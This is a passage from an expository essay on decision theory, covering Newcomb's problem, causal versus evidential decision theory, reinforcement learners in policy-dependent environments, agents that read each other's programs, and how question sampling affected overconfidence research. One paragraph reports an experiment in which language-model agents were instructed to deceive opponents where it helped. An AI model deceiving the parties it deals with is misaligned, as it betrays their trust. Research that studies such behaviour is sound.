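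Yudkowsky and Soares add that the two problems differ under CDT if the agent can bind herself early enough. An agent following CDT would accept a binding promise to one-box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, because the promise would cause the box to be full. She would refuse a binding promise not to smoke, because it would not prevent the cancer. So by CDT's own standards, being a one-boxer causes her to get the million, but being a non-smoker does not cause good health.

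A causalist can accept all this and still recommend two-boxing. Once the agent stands in front of the boxes, it is too late to make promises or affect the prediction. It may have been good for her to be the kind of person who one-boxes, but that doesn't make it rational to give up $1,000 now. Greene thinks that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should admit that rational agents sometimes end up poorer. But he objects to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it rewards agents it expects to one-box, and whether one-boxing is irrational is the question in dispute.

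Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff. He tried to imagine a predictor that punished EDT agents as Newcomb's predictor punishes CDT agents, by openly promising a million for whatever choice EDT counted as irrational. He found this impossible, because EDT counts a choice as rational once the predictor convincingly announces that it goes with a million. Two-boxers can therefore consistently believe, and one-boxers deny, that a predictor may knowingly reward irrational choices in this way.

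Wells tries to break the standoff with a case in which everyone has the same opportunity. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. A person can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it, and paying always leaves her $3,000 worse off. A predictor then switches a light on or off according to the contents and its forecast of whether she will pay:

- If the box contains the cheque and it expects her not to pay, the light is on.
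- If the box contains the bill and it expects her to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light.

She may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. With a perfect predictor, the expected returns according to EDT are as follows.

| Light | Pay for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

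An EDT agent who looked would pay for the box either way and lose $2,000 on average. Knowing this, she spends $2,000 to avoid the light and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The contents of the box don't explain the gap, because the same coin toss determines them for everyone. CDT wins this contest, which is closer to a contest between heuristics than Newcomb's problem is.

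### A losing case for any theory

Equal opportunities do not guarantee that one theory will win everywhere. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to build a case in which any given theory, X, loses. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever sets up the boxes first works out what X recommends, then leaves the opaque box empty if X permits taking it and puts $2,000 inside if X forbids taking it. The agent knows this rule.

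| What X permits | Opaque box | Result for an agent following X | Result for an agent who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 from the transparent box |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 every time, from the transparent box |

In the bottom row, an agent following X may happen to do just as well, but the theory doesn't ensure it.

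The contents of the boxes in this case depend on what X recommends. Nobody predicts the agent's choice or examines the agent, so followers of X and of its rivals find the same boxes. The causalist therefore can't reply that the agents had different opportunities. The case also seems to meet Greene's third condition, because the rewards are defined in terms of a theory but don't depend on whether the agent follows it.

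A defender of X can say X was right to recommend the transparent box. If it had recommended the opaque box, its followers would have found that box empty. But a rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. The right choice would then depend on which theory the chooser follows, which Skalse finds hard to make sense of unless the two choosers are facing different problems.

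He considers that possibility too. Two agents can face identical boxes and see the same things but have different beliefs, because each knows which theory she follows. If a fair comparison requires the same beliefs, X's defeat doesn't count. But that requirement would also rule out some versions of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who knows her own theory can predict that she will one-box and infer that the box is probably full, while a CDT agent can infer that hers is probably empty.

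Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win in every setting. They hope that one theory might match or beat all its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. But they admit they have no precise definition of fairness, and they describe a troublesome case, similar to Skalse's, in which someone punishes anyone who acts as a particular agent would. That agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

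If no theory does best in every case, a ranking of decision theories, like a ranking of heuristics, depends on how often each kind of case occurs. With the figures above, EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT in Newcomb's problem and $1,000 less in the smoking lesion case, so CDT would earn more overall only if lesion cases were more than 979 times as common as Newcomb cases. Someone could revise a theory to avoid losing in Skalse's case, but his method would then produce a new case in which the revised theory loses.

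## Learning agents in environments that inspect their policy

The agents that faced Newcomb's predictor already had a decision theory, but an agent could instead start without one and learn from its winnings. Supporters of ecological rationality rely on this kind of learning. They expect people to keep using the procedures that have worked for them, and so to end up with ones that suit their surroundings. This expectation can fail when the environment responds directly to an agent's policy, which is its full rule for acting, including its probability of choosing each act.

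### Newcomb's problem as a learning task

In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments that respond to an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In the standard model of its surroundings, a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the policy. This dependence can take any form, so the model also covers people who react foolishly to what they know about an agent.

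Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor knows p but not which action the agent will draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5, so one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The average for the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

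| Chance of one-boxing (p) | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. Yet two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing in every row.

Bell and colleagues asked what happens to value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. After each round, the learner updates its estimate for the action it took:

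new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × reward

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With more than one state, the learner also adds the value it expects from the next state. The learner occasionally tries the other actions too, in case its estimates are wrong.

Suppose the learner starts in the middle row. It finds that two-boxing pays 10 and one-boxing pays 5, so it two-boxes more often. As p falls, the predictor fills the box less often and both actions pay less, but two-boxing still pays 5 more. The learner ends up in the bottom row, earning half of what it could have earned. Its estimates are correct by then, since one-boxing would pay nothing under its current policy.

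Like the learner in Newcomb's problem, the angler who overfished her pond trusted an accurate comparison and ended up worse off. But each of her heavy catches left fewer fish for the next day, whereas taking the second box doesn't change what is in the first. The learner ends up with less because the predictor detects its tendency to take both boxes and leaves the first one empty.

The result depends on what the predictor can detect. If it could forecast the act itself with 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing would have the higher average payoff and the same learner would learn to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version. They think their own version is more realistic for computer programs, because someone who has a program's code may know the probability of each act without knowing which one the program will select.

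### Policies a learner can settle on

A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would yield more than the actions it uses. Always two-boxing is ratifiable because one-boxing would yield 0 instead of 5, but always one-boxing is not, because two-boxing would yield 15 instead of 10. The term comes from philosophers who hold, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects look best once the agent has made it. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires this.

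Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that in the long run it chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Suppose it settled on a policy under which some other action had a higher expected reward. Once its estimates became accurate, it would switch to the better action, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

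They also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, meaning that a tiny change in the policy never causes a jump in the rewards. But the best policy may not be ratifiable. The table compares the best policy with the ratifiable ones in five problems.

| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always one-box: 10 | Always two-box: 5 |
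| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time: 5 | The same |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo two thirds of the time: 6.67 | The same |
| Coordination with a copy | Always A: 2 | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A one third of the time: 0.67 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Always the same throw: 0 | Each throw a third of the time: −3 |

In Death in Damascus, a man must be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The man always dies if he always goes to the same city, but he survives half the time if he tosses a coin. In the asymmetric version, dying in Aleppo is worth 5, which makes it easier to tell whether a learner has found the best policy or is choosing at random.

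Learning can find the best policy here. Bell and colleagues ran softmax learners, which give a higher probability to actions that look better and gradually become more decisive. In the asymmetric version, the learners reliably came to choose Aleppo about two thirds of the time, provided they became decisive slowly enough. If the man goes to Aleppo too often, Damascus becomes safer and he moves back towards it. This feedback corrects him, whereas in Newcomb's problem feedback keeps pushing the learner away from the best policy.

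In the coordination game, the agent plays against someone who follows the same policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. A learner that settles on B has no reason to switch, since it would get nothing by choosing A while its opponent keeps choosing B. Feedback can therefore lead a learner to the best policy or to one that gets half as much, depending on where it starts.

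Some learners, such as epsilon-greedy ones, never settle in Death in Damascus. An epsilon-greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimate except on a small fraction of rounds, when it tries another, so it can never choose between the two cities with equal probability. If it explores in 1 per cent of rounds, it goes to one city with 99 per cent probability at any moment. Because Death responds to its current policy rather than its long-run record, it averages only 0.2, even if over the years it spends half its time in each city.

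Softmax learners can also fail to settle on a policy. In what Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose three actions equally often, but a softmax learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away from it. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a learner almost surely never settles.

They suspect that the same happens in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. In this game, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent makes each throw with the same probability as the agent. They have no proof, but their simulated learners kept switching throws, and the epsilon-greedy ones did so in longer and longer cycles.

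A learner can do better by never settling on a policy. An epsilon-greedy learner that explores 1 per cent of the time nearly always makes the same throw as its opponent, so it draws nearly every game and averages about −0.09. If it settled on the ratifiable policy, it would average −3.

Exploration can be harmful too. Suppose a learner starts by one-boxing, expects no more than 10 from two-boxing, and never tries it. It earns 10 in every round, while a learner that explores discovers the extra 5 from two-boxing and ends up earning 5. This resembles a less-is-more effect, except that the learner that knows less earns more despite having less accurate beliefs. In the city contests, more accurate judgements meant a better score.

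### The tempting button

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) presents 25 environments for testing agents. Each environment can run copies of the agent to find out what it would do in other situations, including ones that never arise. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero, and therefore for ignoring rewards. Another rewards it for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse.

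An agent's score is its average reward per turn, with each environment weighted 1/25. Alexander and colleagues also ran a version of each environment with the sign of each reward reversed, so that an agent that ignores its surroundings should score zero.

In Tempting Button, the agent enters a new room every turn, and one room in four has a button. If there is a button, the agent gains a point for pushing it and loses a point for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the environment uses a copy of the agent to see whether the agent would have pushed one. The agent loses a point if it would have and gains a point if it would not, regardless of what it does in that room.

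- Always pushing earns 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 a turn.
- Never pushing earns 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5 a turn.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners five times each, for 100,000 turns per run. An agent that pushes a share p of the buttons scores 0.5 − p, so we can use a learner's score to estimate how often it pushed.

| Learner | Average reward per turn | Share of buttons pushed, from the formula |
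|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | almost 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four learners did worse than an agent that tosses a coin in front of each button, which would score zero. Whenever a learner sees a button, pushing it earns 2 points more than leaving it alone. The penalties for being an agent that pushes buttons come in other rooms, where the learner's actions don't affect the reward.

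The theorem of Bell and colleagues applies to Q-learning and DQN because both estimate the values of actions. It explains why they were heading towards always pushing, which is the only ratifiable policy here. The theorem doesn't cover A2C and PPO, which adjust their probabilities more directly, but they also pushed most of the buttons. All four methods date from 2017 or earlier, so their scores don't show what newer systems can do.

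Alexander and colleagues proposed a modification called the reality check. Before acting, the modified agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as it normally would. If not, it concludes that the situation isn't real and repeats its first action from then on. The modification changes only what a copy of the agent does in histories that could not have happened, so the agent's results stay the same in an ordinary environment, which runs no copies.

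The modification is meant to make the environment easier to learn. In the environment that rewards ignoring rewards, a copy of the agent with all its rewards set to zero will eventually find a past action that it would not have taken. From then on, the copy repeats its first action, and the environment simply rewards that action and punishes all others. The table gives average scores over the whole battery.

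| Agent | Original | With the reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

All four standard learners improved, PPO by far the most. But the modification cannot help with Tempting Button, where the imagined room differs from the real one only in having a button. Every past action in the history is one the agent really took, so the check finds nothing wrong.

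The agent called Simple scored highest. It takes the first action for which it has never been punished after the same observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute this result to their battery being too unsophisticated. In a later journal version, they call environments such as Tempting Button far too simplistic to serve as practical benchmarks.

Alexander and colleagues therefore combined some of these environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In one combination, the agent has two joysticks that move the cart in the same way, and it is penalized for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its past rewards had been zero. The reality check clearly helped both DQN and PPO. The researchers accept that someone could design environments that punish agents for freezing, but they consider such environments contrived.

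### Choosing among whole policies

A learner can avoid the trap in Newcomb's problem by estimating the values of policies instead of actions. Suppose it one-boxes for a hundred rounds and then two-boxes for a hundred, and the predictor responds to whichever policy the learner is following. The learner averages 10 in the first block and 5 in the second, so it learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this kind usually find the best of the policies they consider.

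In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built agents that choose this way. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose models may not include the true world. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possibility and judges a policy by its average result, weighted by those probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without probabilities, and it judges a policy by its expected result in the worst of them. It picks the policy with the best worst case from a list of candidates, then draws an action from that policy.

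In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), so the policy earns on average

10 × [p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 20a − 11, which is positive when a is greater than 0.55. With a = 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 and always two-boxing earns $2. In the simulations, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

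This is limited evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to handle. An ordinary agent that calculated the expected value of each policy would have made the same choices. The experiment supports choosing among policies, but it does not show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could discover how a predictor works.

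Aryal and colleagues tested the worst-case rule separately, in an environment that doesn't respond to the policy. The agent chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward more often. In risky worlds, choosing that arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The table shows each agent's median shortfall from the best policy for someone who knew the world.

| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right probability of risk | Bayesian agent that expected 1% risky worlds |
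|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

(The Bayesian figures are for agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected value. In the bottom row, the last two columns describe the same agent.)

The infra-Bayesian agent never has to estimate how common risky worlds are, which protects it from a disastrous mistake. In mostly safe worlds, however, its caution makes it lose much more than the Bayesian agent does.

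### Agents that read each other's programs

Other agents can also inspect a policy. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before choosing. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two copies earn 3 each.

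If one player replaces her copy with a program that always defects, her opponent's program detects the difference and defects too, so she gets 1 instead of 3. Neither player can gain by changing programs, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Defecting would have raised her payoff to 5 if her opponent's move had stayed fixed. As in Newcomb's problem, a policy can do worse even though the act it recommends would do better with everything else unchanged.

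The exact-copy program defects if a single variable in its opponent's program is renamed. Two programs can therefore behave identically and still earn different amounts, so a ranking would partly measure how they were written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses programs that look for proofs instead. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates only if it can find a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots both find such a proof and cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

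Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information eight fixed programs could get about each other. They used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. The population ended up cooperating more when the programs could get more information.

An arbitrary program is much harder to read than one designed to be read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models have since made reading unfamiliar code more practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for instance, uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's policy.

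Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying mainly on names such as "Tit for Tat".

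They then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each ten-round match, the agents could see the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

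The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other, mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. They were learning about whole programs, as a learner must in Newcomb's problem, although the opponent's program also kept changing.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to work out which type of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. Even when agents had full access to the code, their ranking depended on the game and the population.

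Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. In his game, one player decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it, and the other cannot respond. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the first player's strategy implies. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. A player who receives v gets a utility of ln(1 + v), so with 60 to divide, taking everything gives the first player 4.11, and sharing gives each player 3.43.

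Taking therefore always gives the decider more in the current round. But strategies that always take get little when the roles are reversed, because most other strategies read them and refuse to share. The next table applies Glass's scoring formula to the decisions in his tournament of nine strategies.

| Strategy | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with anyone who would share with you | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
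| Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

(Both counts include the round each strategy plays against itself.)

The strategy that always shares does worse because three of the conditional strategies do not share with unconditional sharers. Glass concludes that conditional cooperation does best over a wide range of payoffs, but the scores depend on which nine strategies he entered and on how the language model interprets them.

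Language models can also change their play when they learn only that an opponent resembles them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was to them in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in seven of ten trials, and went back to defecting as similarity rose further.

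Some of the models reasoned like causal decision theorists, treating the opponent's choice as outside their control, and others treated their own choice as evidence of what the opponent would do. Kundu and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity figures that were random noise. These two models' cooperation in those trials is not evidence that they had worked out how the opponent would respond to their policy.

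### Restarting the environment

A tester can still score whole policies with V(d) in these environments, but she has to describe the environment e as a rule for responding to policies, keep that rule fixed, and restart the environment for each policy. In Tempting Button, never pushing then scores +0.5 and always pushing scores −0.5. When other agents read the policy, she also has to use the same agents in every run.

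An agent can run this test on itself by following one policy for a while and then another, but only if the environment detects the change. Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads the agent's policy once, before the first round, when the agent one-boxes half the time. The predictor then fills the opaque box in half the rounds, whatever the agent does. The agent averages 5 per round while it always one-boxes and 10 while it always two-boxes, so it settles on two-boxing. If a tester instead restarts the environment for each policy, so that the predictor reads that policy before the first round, always one-boxing earns 10 per round and always two-boxing earns 5.

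## How the test problems are sampled

A tester can find out which policy earns more in Newcomb's problem by restarting the problem for each policy. To rank decision theories overall, she also has to choose a set of problems, and a poor choice can produce a striking result by itself. Psychologists discovered this during a long dispute about overconfidence.

In the usual experiment on overconfidence, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how confident they are in each answer, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent (certainty). Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they get right. By the end of the 1980s, psychologists had found it so often, and had so little success reducing it, that many regarded it as a basic defect of human judgement.

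### Representative design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik had argued decades earlier that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. Under his representative design, a researcher defines a class of objects from people's natural surroundings, such as all the large cities in their country, and asks questions about a random sample of them.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, applied this idea to overconfidence. They proposed that someone who can't recall an answer looks for a cue that separates the two options, and uses the cue's validity as her confidence. For example, among large West German cities at the time, the football cue pointed to the larger city in 91 per cent of the pairs it separated. A person who has learned this from experience will be 91 per cent confident when she uses the cue, and she will be right about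 91 times in 100 on random pairs that it separates.

Suppose a quizmaster wants a harder test and picks 100 pairs of cities, including 30 in which the smaller city has the team. The person answering reasons exactly as before and is just as confident, but she gets only 70 right, so she seems overconfident by 21 points.

Quiz writers have good reason to pick questions that mislead people. Gigerenzer and colleagues expect a quiz to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone gets it wrong. Temperature is a plausible cue to latitude, but New York is colder than Rome and farther south, as Collins (2018) explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*. A quiz would be unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome, because temperature gives the right answer there. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no study of confidence in knowledge that had defined a class of objects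 and drawn its questions at random from that class.

The researchers ran two experiments with students at the University of Konstanz. In the first, 80 students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The 300 questions covered all possible pairs of 25 cities, which they had picked at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The second experiment had 97 students and 210 pairs from a new random sample of 21 cities.

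| Experiment | Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| First | Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Second | General knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Second | Random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Sampling the questions at random removed nearly all the overconfidence. In the first experiment the researchers also warned half the students about overconfidence, and offered half of them a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. Neither the warning nor the prize reduced overconfidence.

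After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On average, their estimates were about one too low for the general-knowledge questions and about nine too low for the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues think the students based these estimates on their experience of earlier tests, which had contained many misleading questions. If so, the students relied on that experience to estimate their totals, even though they used their knowledge of cities to judge each answer.

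### Hard questions and misleading ones

The random questions were also easier, and people are generally more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues selected 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and found the same overconfidence on both. This shows that subject didn't matter, but difficulty could still explain the difference between the random and selected questions.

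Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made this objection in 1992. They had asked people to compare American states and found overconfidence too. People got 68 per cent right on the states' populations, 51 per cent on voting rates and 49 per cent on levels of education. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, cited this study and another as evidence that overconfidence can survive random sampling when the questions are slightly harder. They also doubted that anyone could say what a representative set of questions about politics or baseball would be.

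A defender of the 1991 theory can reasonably answer that it requires people to know the cues from experience, and that few people have much experience of voting rates in other states. But the theory would be impossible to test if it counted a topic as familiar only when overconfidence disappeared.

Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, reported in 1994 that overconfidence was close to zero on representative questions. By 2000, there were enough studies to separate the effect of how hard the questions were from the effect of how they were chosen. That year, in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from representative ones. Average confidence was 73 per cent in both groups. People got 64 per cent of the selected questions right and 72 per cent of the representative ones, so they were overconfident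 by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the representative ones.

They then took the hard representative sets, on which people had scored below 70 per cent, and matched them with selected sets of the same difficulty. People averaged 65 per cent correct on both, but they were overconfident by 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the representative ones. Selection therefore increased overconfidence even when difficulty was equal, though it accounted for only half of the overconfidence on the selected questions.

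Part of the rest may come from the way researchers measure confidence. Someone who gets half the answers right cannot appear underconfident, because 50 per cent is the lowest confidence she can state. Any random error in how she uses the scale therefore counts as overconfidence. A few unlucky answers also lower her accuracy and so raise her measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by about six points for each ten-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by about two, which chance could explain.

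Difficulty also doesn't explain a result that puzzled David Ronis and Frank Yates in 1987. People in their study found basketball results harder to predict than general-knowledge questions, yet were less overconfident about them. The selection of questions may explain this, because general-knowledge questions can be chosen for being misleading and upcoming games can't.

Juslin and colleagues had helped develop the theory they were defending. The evidence also doesn't show that people are free of overconfidence in general. In an earlier review, Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remained even with representative questions. Overconfidence also depends on the task. Hansson, Juslin and Winman report in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people often judge probabilities fairly realistically but become extremely overconfident when they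 have to produce an interval for an unknown quantity. For two-choice questions of general knowledge, however, most of the average overconfidence seems to have come from how the questions were selected.

### A mixed score for CDT and EDT

Philosophers compare decision theories on problems such as Newcomb's because the theories disagree there. This is a sensible way to learn what each theory implies. But Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, point out that the questions that best distinguish two ways of deciding may not show how well either does in general.

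To see what this means for CDT and EDT, suppose an agent meets n Newcomb-like problems and m problems like the smoking lesion. Let x and z again be the sums in the two boxes, and Δ the share of predictions that change with the agent's theory. On each Newcomb-like problem, an EDT agent who one-boxes gains Δz − x more than a CDT agent on average. On a lesion-like problem she refrains from something harmless and loses s. Over the whole set,

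EDT's lead = n × (Δz − x) − m × s

If Δz is greater than x, EDT leads when

n/m > s/(Δz − x)

With x = 1, z = 100, Δ = 0.5 and s = 5, EDT gains 49 on each Newcomb-like problem and loses 5 on each lesion-like one. It leads if Newcomb-like problems are more than 5/49 (about a tenth) as common as lesion-like ones. The table varies Δ and keeps the other values fixed.

| Δ | EDT's gain on a Newcomb-like problem | Newcomb-like problems needed per 100 lesion-like ones |
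|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | more than 5 |
| 0.5 | 49 | more than 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | more than 55 |
| 0.02 | 1 | more than 500 |
| 0.01 | 0 | EDT cannot lead |

Problems on which the theories agree don't appear in the formula, because they add nothing to the difference. Suppose 10,000 decisions include 20 Newcomb-like problems and 100 lesion-like ones. EDT's total lead is 980 − 500 = 480, an average of 4 per problem on which the theories disagree, but less than 0.05 per decision overall. A tester who leaves out the other 9,880 decisions will still rank the theories correctly, but will greatly exaggerate how much the choice between them matters.

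She can't leave out the frequencies, though, and those of rare problems are hard to estimate. Suppose that in a large population of decisions, 10 in every 10,000 are Newcomb-like and 100 are lesion-like, which makes the theories almost equal. A random sample of 10,000 decisions will usually contain between 4 and 16 Newcomb-like problems. If it also contains 100 lesion-like ones, CDT leads by 304 when there are 4 Newcomb-like problems, and EDT leads by 284 when there are 16. The tester could trust the ranking only if her sample were much larger, or if the ratio of Newcomb-like to lesion-like problems were much further from a tenth.

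If evidentialists are right that noticing the craving removes EDT's reason to refrain, s is zero, and EDT leads as soon as the sample contains one Newcomb-like problem with Δz greater than x. If this defence works for only four agents in five, the average loss falls from 5 to 1, and EDT needs about 2 Newcomb-like problems per 100 lesion-like ones instead of about 10. But if the defence also leads EDT agents to take both boxes, the two theories act alike in both kinds of problem and tie. The tester therefore has to choose a version of EDT before she counts anything.

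The frequencies matter because each of the two theories loses in one kind of problem. But an agent who one-boxes and smokes, as functional decision theory recommends, does at least as well as followers of either theory in every row of the table, so the mixture of problems changes only the size of her lead.

### How common policy-dependent problems are

Bell and colleagues believe that Newcomb-like situations are common when AI systems deal with people or with each other. They support this with examples, mainly the driverless car, rather than a count.

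Suppose a company wants to know whether its cars should drive carefully. It could choose a careful or a more aggressive style at random each day, without telling other drivers. Careful driving would probably do better, because it prevents accidents and adds only a little time. But once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Bell and colleagues cite reports from 2016 and 2020 of drivers bullying cautious driverless cars in this way.

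The trial could mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. Careful driving makes a trip 2 minutes longer but prevents accidents that the passenger would count as a loss of 5 minutes, so it comes out 3 minutes ahead in the trial. If drivers who expect the car to give way delay it by another 6 minutes per trip, a policy of always driving carefully is 3 minutes worse than never doing so. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with x = 3 and z = 6, and the careful policy is better only if it changes the expectations of fewer than half the drivers.

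Even so, CDT and EDT may agree about the car. If drivers learn how it behaves only by watching it, giving way today causes more of them to cut in tomorrow, and CDT counts that as a disadvantage of giving way. Much of reputation works this way, so a case that involves reputation is not necessarily a Newcomb problem.

The theories can give different recommendations if the car is one of 10,000 copies that drivers can't tell apart. One car's behaviour then changes the drivers' expectations by about one part in 10,000, which delays its own passenger by almost nothing. If each car serves only its own passenger, CDT therefore recommends careful driving. EDT recommends the other style, because it counts the car's choice as evidence of what the other 9,999 will do. But if every car serves all the passengers, CDT also recommends the other style, because the tiny delays add up to 6 minutes over the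 whole fleet.

The evidence about agents that read each other's code, or learn how similar they are, comes from experiments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave their language models the code, and Kundu and colleagues gave theirs the similarity figures. The results show that some agents can respond to a policy, but they don't show how often agents outside a laboratory have the opportunity to do so.

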